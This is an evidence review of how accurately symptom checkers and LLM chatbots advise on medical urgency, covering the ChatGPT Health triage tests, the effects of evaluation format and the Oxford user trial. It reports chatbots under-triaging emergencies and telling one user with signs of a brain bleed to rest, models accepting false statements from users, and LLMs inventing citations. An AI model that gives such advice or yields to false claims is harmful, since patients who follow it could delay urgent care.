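Symptom checkers give the right advice about urgency a little over half the time, about as often as people do without them. The evidence on chatbots is harder to interpret. In the best-known test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but that figure comes from just two illnesses. When another team gave the same cases to six newer models, they under-triaged 17% to 50% of them, depending on how the team asked for the answer.

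### Symptom checkers against written cases

In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. A third of the cases needed emergency care, a third needed a doctor but not an emergency department, and a third needed only self-care. The tools gave the right advice 57% of the time. They were right in 80% of emergencies but only 33% of self-care cases, because most of their mistakes were recommending more urgent care than the patient needed.

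The best tool scored 78% and the worst 33%. A tool can score 33% by recommending emergency care every time, as the app iTriage did, because a third of the vignettes were emergencies.

*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test in 2020 with 22 apps and the same 45 vignettes. The median app scored 56%, down from 59% in 2015, and the apps had become less cautious. In 2015 they made nearly three over-triage errors for every under-triage error, but by 2020 the two were about equally common.

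*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies, including some in which lay people judged written cases without help. The table combines its averages with Schmieding's figures, which leave out apps that never recommend self-care.

| Who judged the cases | Emergencies correct | Non-emergency cases correct | Self-care cases correct |
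|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers, 2015 | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| Symptom checkers, 2020 | 57% | 72% | 46% |
| Lay people | 68% | 71% | 36% |
| LLMs of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation | 67% | 94% | 11% |

A tool that told everybody to see a doctor would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the other two. The early LLMs nearly did this on minor complaints, recommending professional care for about nine in ten of the people who didn't need it.

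The drop in the symptom checkers' emergency score from 79% to 57% is worrying, but it doesn't mean that individual apps got worse, because only eight of the 15 apps from 2015 were still available in 2020, and five of those eight had improved overall. Still, popular apps in 2020 gave users little help. Of the 22 apps, four beat the typical lay person at recognising emergencies and five at deciding whether to see a professional at all, but none did both.

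Even when the 2020 apps put the correct diagnosis first, their triage advice was wrong 38% of the time. An AI system that solves the *New England Journal*'s hardest cases may therefore still give wrong advice about when to go to hospital.

Scores for a single app can vary widely between studies. Kopka and colleagues found results for one app, Symptomate, ranging from 11.5% to 77.8%. An app can improve over time, but the studies also used different cases and scoring rules. The number of urgency levels also ranged from two to six, and the right level is harder to pick when there are more of them.

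### What people did with the advice

Health services hoped that symptom checkers would keep people with minor complaints at home, but the tools' advice makes that difficult. In April 2024, people in England completed 661,987 sessions on NHS 111 Online, the health service's triage website. According to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*, 21% of the sessions ended with advice to get an ambulance or emergency treatment, and 8% with advice on self-care. Kopka and colleagues cite an NHS evaluation in which such tools did not seem to reduce the use of health care.

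Surveys of users seem to contradict this, since many say that a symptom checker made them plan less urgent care. *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) analysed 158,083 sessions with the symptom checker Buoy. Among people who had a plan both before and after the session, 32% lowered the urgency of their plan and 4% raised it. But Buoy offered "self-treatment" and "watch and wait" as answers only after the session, so someone who had always meant to wait could count as having lowered the urgency of their plan. The sample also covers only the 12% of sessions in which people answered both questions.

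*Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* reports a smaller shift in the same direction. Patients in a British GP's waiting room tried the symptom checker Ada, and 86% said it wouldn't have changed what they did next. About 13% would have sought less urgent care, and 1% would have gone to an emergency department. They had already decided to see a doctor, so they had more room to choose less urgent care than more urgent care.

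Neither study checked whether the advice was right or what people did next. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, the survey of Isabel's users, provides a little evidence on behaviour. Isabel had advised 26 of the users surveyed to go to an emergency department, and 14 went.

People may find it easier to follow advice to stay at home. In *Health Information Seeking From an Intelligent Web-Based Symptom Checker*, 76% of Buoy users intended to follow its advice, and the intention was strongest among those told to watch and wait. If they act on those intentions, under-triage is the mistake they are least likely to correct.

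A good symptom checker can improve people's judgment of urgency, at least in written cases. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 600 lay people in Germany judge the urgency of a case written by a real patient, then showed them advice from either Ada or ChatGPT. The share of correct answers rose from 53% to 64% with Ada's advice but stayed at about 54% with advice from the March 2024 version of ChatGPT.

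### The test of ChatGPT Health

A team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version had only symptoms and history, and the other also included measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. According to the study log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI has since replaced.

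The team ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, for a total of 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care (for example, no insurance), and whether somebody had played down the symptoms. Three doctors had decided how urgent each case was. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes. The main results come from the other half, which had a single right answer.

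| Right answer | Number of answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 35% and 48% are the shares that ChatGPT Health got right. The failure rates are 65% and 52%, as AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports.

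The 64 emergency answers come from only four vignettes: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma answers and five of the 32 ketoacidosis answers. The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies therefore mostly reflects repeated errors on one patient with asthma.

After a journal reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to about one in six. This figure depends on how many easy emergencies the researchers include, so it isn't the true rate either. The less obvious emergencies may also matter more in practice, because people who recognise a stroke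 can call an ambulance without consulting a chatbot.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood oxygen was low, and the carbon dioxide level was slightly raised, a sign that breathing may be about to fail. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

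That is a bad answer for someone with those results. But measuring carbon dioxide takes a blood test, so a patient who knows the number has probably already reached a clinic. The version without measurements is closer to what someone would type at home, but doctors are also more likely to disagree about the right answer to it.

Including measurements raised overall accuracy on the single-answer cases from 55% to 78%, but lowered it in ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health sent all 16 patients without laboratory results to the emergency department, but only 11 of the 16 with them. In some of its explanations, it described the patient's normal potassium or stable vital signs as reassuring.

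The figure for over-triage also comes from only four home-care scenarios, which were a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. By the doctors' standard, 31 of the 32 answers about the rectal bleeding were too urgent. The 65% counts advice to book a routine appointment for the bleeding as the same error as advice to go to the emergency department. Without measurements, 95% of the home-care answers were too urgent, close to the rate for the earlier LLMs.

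### When somebody plays down the symptoms

ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13% of answers when somebody had played down the symptoms and in 3% when nobody had. Those raw figures give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The widely quoted odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same case. It makes the finding sound stronger than it is, as though a dismissive relative makes ChatGPT Health far more likely to keep a patient at home.

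The odds ratio also includes changes in either direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. All 40 were in vignettes for which the doctors had accepted two levels of urgency. More than half of the changed answers must still have been acceptable, because ChatGPT Health gave only about 18 unacceptable answers to these vignettes. In the urgent cases with a single right answer, under-triage was slightly less common when somebody had played down the symptoms (13% against 18%), though the difference could be due to chance.

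The team found no clear effect of race or gender, but the emergency sample was too small to rule one out. The results are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage.

ChatGPT Health also had a banner that directed people in a suicidal crisis to a hotline. The team tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. For one patient who had thought of a method of suicide, it appeared every time when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included laboratory results and vital signs.

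The alert banner was unreliable at every level of suicide risk. It appeared in 17% of answers about patients with a suicide method in mind, 24% of those about patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% of those about patients with passive thoughts. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior researcher describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but these rates don't really show that.

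### The same cases in another format

The Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health with a prompt unlike what patients would normally write. The team instructed it to use only the information in the message, give an explanation of at most 150 words, and choose one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer suggested allowing open-ended answers, but the team kept the single format and listed this as a limitation.

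Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the plain variant of each of the 60 vignettes, in which nobody plays down the symptoms and there are no barriers to care. They used the original prompt and three alternatives, which reworded the case as a patient might put it, changed the form of the answer, or did both.

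| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. ChatGPT Health's 52% covers all 16 variants, so comparing it with the 17% doesn't show that newer models are much safer. On the plain variants alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency in four. Its accuracy on all 60 plain vignettes was 80%, about the same as the newer models'.

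The 50% in the third row largely reflects how the answers were graded, so it does not confirm the original finding. Every emergency answer that scored too low had been graded C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the models had typically given more urgent advice. They told the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The scale had no letter for "today", and the two LLMs that graded the free-text answers were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so this advice often came out as C.

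Suppose a chatbot tells the parent of the feverish four-year-old to have the child seen today, and to go straight to hospital if the child becomes hard to wake. A grader could mark that as C or D, depending on which half they count. The advice is sensible if the parent reads all of it and keeps checking the child, but less so if the parent remembers only the first half.

### One letter or a paragraph

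Requiring a letter can also make a model look worse. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro's team used an asthma case of their own and changed only the form of the answer. Each model answered 25 times in each form:

| Model | Emergency care advised, letter | Emergency care advised, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
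| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Given identical information about the patient, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time when it answered in its own words and never when it had to pick a multiple-choice letter. Researchers who used only multiple choice would have concluded that three of these models miss a dangerous asthma attack, although anyone who asked the models in the ordinary way would have got the right advice.

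It isn't clear why this happens. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite related work on the internal activity of smaller, open models. Features associated with medical concepts were active while a model read the case, but not when it produced the letter. This suggests that the models processed the case equally well in both formats and that the problem arose in choosing the answer, though the large commercial models may work differently.

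The results were different for the Mount Sinai cases. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers when they had to give a letter. In free text, they did so in three or six of 12, depending on which LLM did the grading. For asthma without measurements, nearly every answer rated the urgency too low in both formats. So requiring a letter caused the failures in one asthma case, made little difference in another, and prevented failures in ketoacidosis. In an earlier version of the paper, the team had argued that letting patients write naturally restores the models' performance, but they withdrew that claim after testing the original vignettes.

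The results show that the format changes the score, but they don't show that the models are safe. The models produced a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may come from the advice itself and not only from the grading. Most formats had only 12 answers per emergency vignette. A single doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but the sample was small and the team had deliberately weighted it towards difficult cases.

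Neither format shows what a real user would be told, because both stop after one message. By the team's rough count, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. In real use, the patient would reply and the advice might change. A model that must answer with a letter can't ask a question, and grading the free text treats the model's first reply as final.

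The team also tested the models directly rather than through ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia, where they work. A company can add its own instructions to a health product, and those may affect its answers a good deal. When the researchers instructed the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90%, the highest result in the study. They tried this only once per case.

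Neither study covers GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models the product used by July, and either model could do better or worse on the asthma case than the figures above.

### Who wrote the case, and who marked it

Like these two studies, most research on symptom checkers and chatbots is weakened by its use of invented patients. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Semigran's team took its cases from textbooks and similar sources, and two doctors set the right answers. Later studies mostly copied this method. Only five of the 19 studies in the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues used real patients' cases. Textbook cases are clearer than the complaints that make people unsure enough to consult an app. Semigran's vignettes have also been public for years, so developers may have tuned their apps on them.

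Small choices in how a vignette is written can change the correct urgency rating. The Mount Sinai team made the symptoms-only vignettes by removing the measurements from the full ones, but kept the same urgency rating. Their patient with ketoacidosis had type 1 diabetes, and as Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, such a patient would normally have a glucose reading to hand. Rewording a vignette can also change the case, even when the rewrite is supposed to keep every fact. A doctor who checked the 60 patient-style rewrites found that eight had changed the content or urgency of the case, including one that added "I don't have labs".

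Using real cases solves some of these problems and creates others. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used vignettes based on real patients who had been triaged incorrectly. The symptom checker it tested was right in 91% of these cases, which is impressive given that the original triage had been wrong. But people wrote the reports of these cases after the mistakes had come to light, so the reports may include details that nobody asked about during the original triage.

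An app's score also depends partly on who enters the case, just as QMR's depended on the doctor who chose the findings. Schmieding's team used one research assistant with no clinical training, who followed written rules for ambiguous questions. They cite a study in which lay people entered the same information into symptom checkers inconsistently.

The three Mount Sinai doctors who did the marking agreed almost perfectly about urgency, but they were all on the research team and worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled. Fraile Navarro's reviewing doctor disagreed with their view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. Across 15 disputed answers, this doctor's choice of urgency fell within the Mount Sinai range only six times. If doctors disagree this much about a case, some of a model's "errors" are disagreements with the people who marked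 it.

Ramaswamy's team argued that real users would probably get worse advice than the chatbot gave on tidy vignettes, because people leave things out. Fraile Navarro's team replied that a chatbot can ask for what is missing. Both arguments are plausible, and a single-message test can't show which is right. Fraile Navarro's team proposed a scripted conversation, in which researchers fix the patient's answers in advance and score the advice only after the chatbot has asked its questions. For the asthma patient, the script could specify whether the chest tightness returned within four hours of the last inhaler dose, which the chatbot would learn only by asking.

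## Do people make better decisions with a chatbot than without one?

In a British trial of chatbots from 2024, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people using their usual sources, mostly web search, but were worse at naming what might be wrong. The chatbots did well when researchers gave them the whole case, but users left out symptoms and then passed over correct suggestions. Newer systems that interview the user produce better lists of diagnoses, but there is very little evidence on whether they lead to better decisions.

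### What web search adds

Most people without a chatbot would use a search engine, so a chatbot has to beat web search to be worth having. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, measured how much searching helps. In April 2019 they gave 5,000 American adults one short case each and asked them to imagine that a close relative had the symptoms. Each person listed three possible diagnoses and judged how urgently the relative needed care, then searched the web for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

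After the search, the share of people with the right diagnosis on their list rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. The share who correctly judged whether the patient needed care within a day stayed at about 74%. Searching didn't make people more anxious, although searching about a real illness might have. Primary care doctors got 96% of the diagnoses right on the same cases without looking anything up.

Web search had little effect partly because 85% of people kept their first diagnosis. Among the others, 478 changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 268 did the reverse. That is about 1.8 gains for each loss, similar to the ratio for doctors who used QMR and Iliad in the 1990s. The study had no group that reconsidered without searching, so the small gain may not all be due to the web.

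### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared chatbots with whatever people already use. They recruited 1,298 UK adults from an online panel between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

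Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The text included details about the patient's life unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered.

Participants then answered two questions. The first was which of five services the patient needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they all agreed on the answer. For the second, participants explained their choice and named every condition they considered relevant. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain each case, and an answer was correct if it included at least one. Wrong guesses weren't penalized, but chatbot users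 named only 1.33 conditions on average, so they weren't raising their scores by listing everything they could think of.

The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition. The control group's figure was 47%, according to Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had flagged. All four groups chose the right service about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When they were wrong, they tended to choose a service that wasn't urgent enough.

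The paper's abstract describes both results as "no better than the control group". That is accurate for the choice of care, but it understates the result for naming conditions, where chatbot users did clearly worse.

It isn't clear why web search did better. One possible reason is that NHS pages are written for patients and organised by condition, so the name of the disease is hard to miss. People whose chatbot had told them where to go may also have seen less need to write down a diagnosis, in which case the gap in scores would exaggerate the gap in understanding. Either way, the chatbots didn't help people choose the right care.

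The people who used GPT-4o seem to have been satisfied with it anyway. They were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answers went

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions, with no user involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a user | Chose the right service, alone |
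|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with users. Users included a relevant condition in their final answers in about a third of cases. So the rate fell by about 29 percentage points when the chatbot had to rely on a conversation with the user, and by about 30 more between that conversation and the user's final answer.

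Much of the first loss comes from what users typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although participants had all of this in writing. Other users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot less opportunity to suggest anything else.

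The models also made mistakes. One reply was mainly about Saudi Arabia, which the user had mentioned but which had little to do with the case. In another conversation, the model gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

In the most alarming example, two people were given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and the same model, GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency between nearly identical messages. But only the second person had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of this kind of bleed, so missing information partly explains the different answers. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because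 those three symptoms together can also mean meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

The second loss happened when users had to judge the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

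That is not surprising. If a chatbot tells the parent of the feverish four-year-old that the cause could be a common virus, scarlet fever or Kawasaki disease, the parent will have heard of viruses but probably not of Kawasaki disease, and will have no other basis for choosing. Even kidney specialists, who did have a basis, did not use about half of GPT-5's useful corrections. Some of the second loss may also come from the researchers counting every condition the chatbot named as a suggestion, which would include any it mentioned only to call unlikely.

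Some users handled the chatbot well. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, one user steered the conversation back and reached the right answer. Another seems to have held back a symptom on purpose and used it later to test what the chatbot had suggested.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Companies usually test medical chatbots without human users, because that is faster and cheaper. Bean's team checked whether two such tests would have predicted the results of their own study.

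For the first, they took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of 60%. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right. An exam question supplies all the relevant findings and a short list of possible answers. It doesn't test whether a patient would mention those findings or believe the answer.

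In the second test, the researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. This looks much more like real use, but the simulated patients did far better than people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time and choosing the right service 57% of the time.

The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. The simulated patients' scores were unrelated to the human scores for naming conditions, and only weakly related for choosing care. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. Each model had ten simulated conversations per scenario, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten patients chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. People given the same scenario type very different things, whereas an LLM playing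 the patient probably passes on most of the important details in the case description and then follows the advice.

These results make it hard to judge systems that researchers have tested only in simulation. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It included the right flowchart in its top three 95% of the time and navigated the charts with 99% accuracy. The design is sensible, because a flowchart makes the chatbot ask about things the patient may not think to mention. But all the conversations were simulated, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would work with people.

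### Old models, small fees and imagined illness

The models in the Oxford trial are now several generations old, but they already named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when given the full text. That leaves a more knowledgeable model little room to improve at naming conditions. A newer chatbot would have to help by asking better questions or explaining its answers more clearly. It may well do both, but confirming that would require a trial with people.

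Choosing the right level of care is different, because the models by themselves were right only 56% of the time. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Reasoning models such as o4-mini did get better at recognising when people could look after themselves. People now use models newer than o4-mini.

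Another objection is that the participants received only £2.25 each and had little reason to try hard. The control group received the same amount, so low effort can't by itself explain why chatbot users did worse than people who searched the web. But low effort could have hurt the chatbot users more, because a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, while an NHS page is the same for every reader.

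The German trial of Ada and ChatGPT paid participants a small bonus for a correct final answer, and ChatGPT still didn't help them. That trial also had no conversation that could go wrong, because Kopka and colleagues entered the full cases themselves. The results for the different kinds of case show what happened:

| Right answer | Correct before and after Ada's advice | Correct before and after ChatGPT's advice |
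|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 64% → 82% | 68% → 91% |
| See a doctor | 83% → 83% | 84% → 86% |
| Self-care | 13% → 37% | 16% → 8% |

The gains in emergencies could be due to chance, but the changes in self-care are clear. Ada's advice led some people to decide they could stay at home, while ChatGPT's led some to decide against it. One participant said in an interview for the same study that they had been fairly sure the symptoms weren't urgent, then felt confused because ChatGPT had listed the worst diagnoses first. Participants who struggled to reconcile the advice with what they already believed tended to choose more urgent care.

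When participants started with the wrong answer and Ada's advice was right, they switched to the right answer in only 63 of 170 cases. So lay people often don't follow correct advice, even when the software has all the facts.

The hardest objection to answer is that participants only imagined being ill. A person in pain might describe the symptoms more fully than someone reading about them, or might be too frightened to think clearly. Using cases written by real patients doesn't settle this, since participants still have to imagine the symptoms. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, lay people judged urgency correctly in 62% of such cases and 61% of traditional ones. With the patients' cases, they recognised more of the emergencies but fewer of the complaints that needed only self-care.

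Real illnesses also last longer than one conversation. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients in China who kept diaries for four weeks while they used chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao. Their conditions ranged from migraine to thyroid cancer, and one patient saw a clinician ten times in those weeks. A patient like that can ask a doctor about a chatbot's mistake at the next visit, which participants in the Oxford trial could not do. The study was small, and it excluded ten people whose diary entries were too brief or off topic, so it probably describes unusually committed users.

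### Chatbots that ask more questions

Doctors ask questions rather than rely on patients to volunteer everything that matters. Based on the Oxford trial, the AAFP argued that chatbots need to get much better at asking the right questions. Some newer systems are designed to do this.

Google researchers ran the largest test of the idea. For *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues recruited Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own and did not pay them. This addresses two of the objections to the Oxford trial. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed a conversation with one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of those four covered the standard questions doctors learn to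 ask, such as when the symptoms started and what makes them worse, and the other two chose their own questions.

The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that participants said they had received from a health professional. A panel of doctors reviewed 517 of these cases. The interviewing versions were on average 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. The top five included the right diagnosis in 78% of cases with the standard questions and 72% with the chatbot's own, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the chatbot ask questions therefore seems to matter more than the choice of questions.

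Other doctors read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses, which were less accurate than the chatbot's. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because they couldn't question or examine the patients. The accuracy figures also depend on the 9% of participants who reported a diagnosis. Some of them already had the diagnosis before the conversation and may have described their symptoms with it in mind.

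A bigger limitation is that the study measured the chatbot's list but not what people did with it. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or garbled information from users, but that explains only why GPT-4o failed to mention relevant conditions, not why users failed to pick up its correct suggestions. If perfect interviewing had let GPT-4o mention a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations instead of 65.7%, and users had still picked up about half of its correct suggestions, they would have named a relevant condition a little under half the time, roughly as often as the control group did with web search. To clearly beat web search, a chatbot also has to communicate its correct suggestions well enough that users pick up more of them.

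Sayres, Hao and colleagues worked on both problems in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025). Their chatbot, also from Google, asks clarifying questions in one column and keeps its best answer so far in another, so the answer doesn't get lost in the conversation. In a blinded comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. They rated the new chatbot as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people said they valued clarifying questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns.

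That removes one worry, that users would lose patience with being interviewed. But the study measured satisfaction, not accuracy, and the people who used GPT-4o in the Oxford trial also liked it.

### Trials with real decisions

A few studies come closer to what patients decide. In one, 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. It gave them a list of possible diagnoses and sometimes suggested next steps to discuss with the doctor. The list included the diagnosis that was later confirmed in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*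 (2026). These results are encouraging, but every patient already had an appointment and a doctor watching. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved anyone's decisions.

The most direct positive result comes from Cotte and colleagues' study of a symptom assessment tool, which Xi (2026) summarises in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*. The study looked at both the care patients intended to seek and the care they then got. After using the tool, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Some people would have changed their plans anyway as their symptoms eased or got worse, so a randomised comparison would be more convincing. Still, the result fits the German trial, where Ada also helped people.

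There is much less evidence about the general chatbots that most people use. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that researchers know "next to nothing" about patients who use them.

Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, describes a Chinese trial that may help answer this question. In it, 6,360 people each judged a short case, consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine, and judged the case again. The design is close to Levine and Mehrotra's but adds a chatbot group. The researchers finished collecting data in July 2025, but the entry, last updated that November, gives no results.

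The researchers plan to exclude anyone who finished in under three minutes in the search group, but under six in the DeepSeek group. The limits may differ because talking to a chatbot takes longer, but if the stricter limit removes more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group, the results will make DeepSeek look better than it is.

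## What errors do research agents make that older programs could not?

The older programs could leave out the right disease or list irrelevant ones, but they couldn't invent a disease, a study or a dose. An LLM can do all three, and its false sentences read just like the true ones around them. In tests of chatbots and research agents, 3% to 13% of cited links apparently led to pages that had never existed. Other citations lead to real articles that don't support the claim. Models also often accept false statements from a document or the user.

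### What a fixed list prevented

INTERNIST-1 could suggest a disease only if Myers and his students had written a profile of it. QMR's 85 suggestions for the man with the bloodstream infection were all wrong, but they were all real diseases. The fixed vocabulary also prevented doctors from entering signs that don't exist, though they could still enter signs that the patient didn't have. INTERNIST-1 ranked diseases on the findings alone, so a doctor's theory could influence the result only through the findings she chose to enter.

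The older programs' knowledge contained mistakes, since experts had estimated most of the numbers. But a wrong number affected every user in the same way, and developers could correct it once somebody noticed it. An LLM may answer the same question wrongly one time and correctly the next.

LLMs still make the old mistake of leaving out the right disease. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a Mass General Brigham study, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their failure rates often exceeded 80% when they were asked which diseases could explain a patient's symptoms.

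That figure sounds worse than it is, because a model failed a question unless it chose every right option and no wrong ones. With partial credit, accuracy was about 75%, according to Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*. The two figures are compatible, since a model that judges each option correctly 75% of the time would get all six options on a question right only 18% of the time. The researchers switched off web search and the optional reasoning settings, so the study measures what the models could do from memory, not what a research agent would produce.

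### False statements

How often chatbots make false statements about health depends heavily on what people ask. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held at an American university in autumn 2024, in which 34 people put 212 health questions to four chatbots. A physician rated each answer, and 76% were acceptably accurate. GPT-4o scored 85%, though on only 26 answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produced most of the answers, scored 74%. The organisers offered $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, so some contestants were probably trying to get bad answers.

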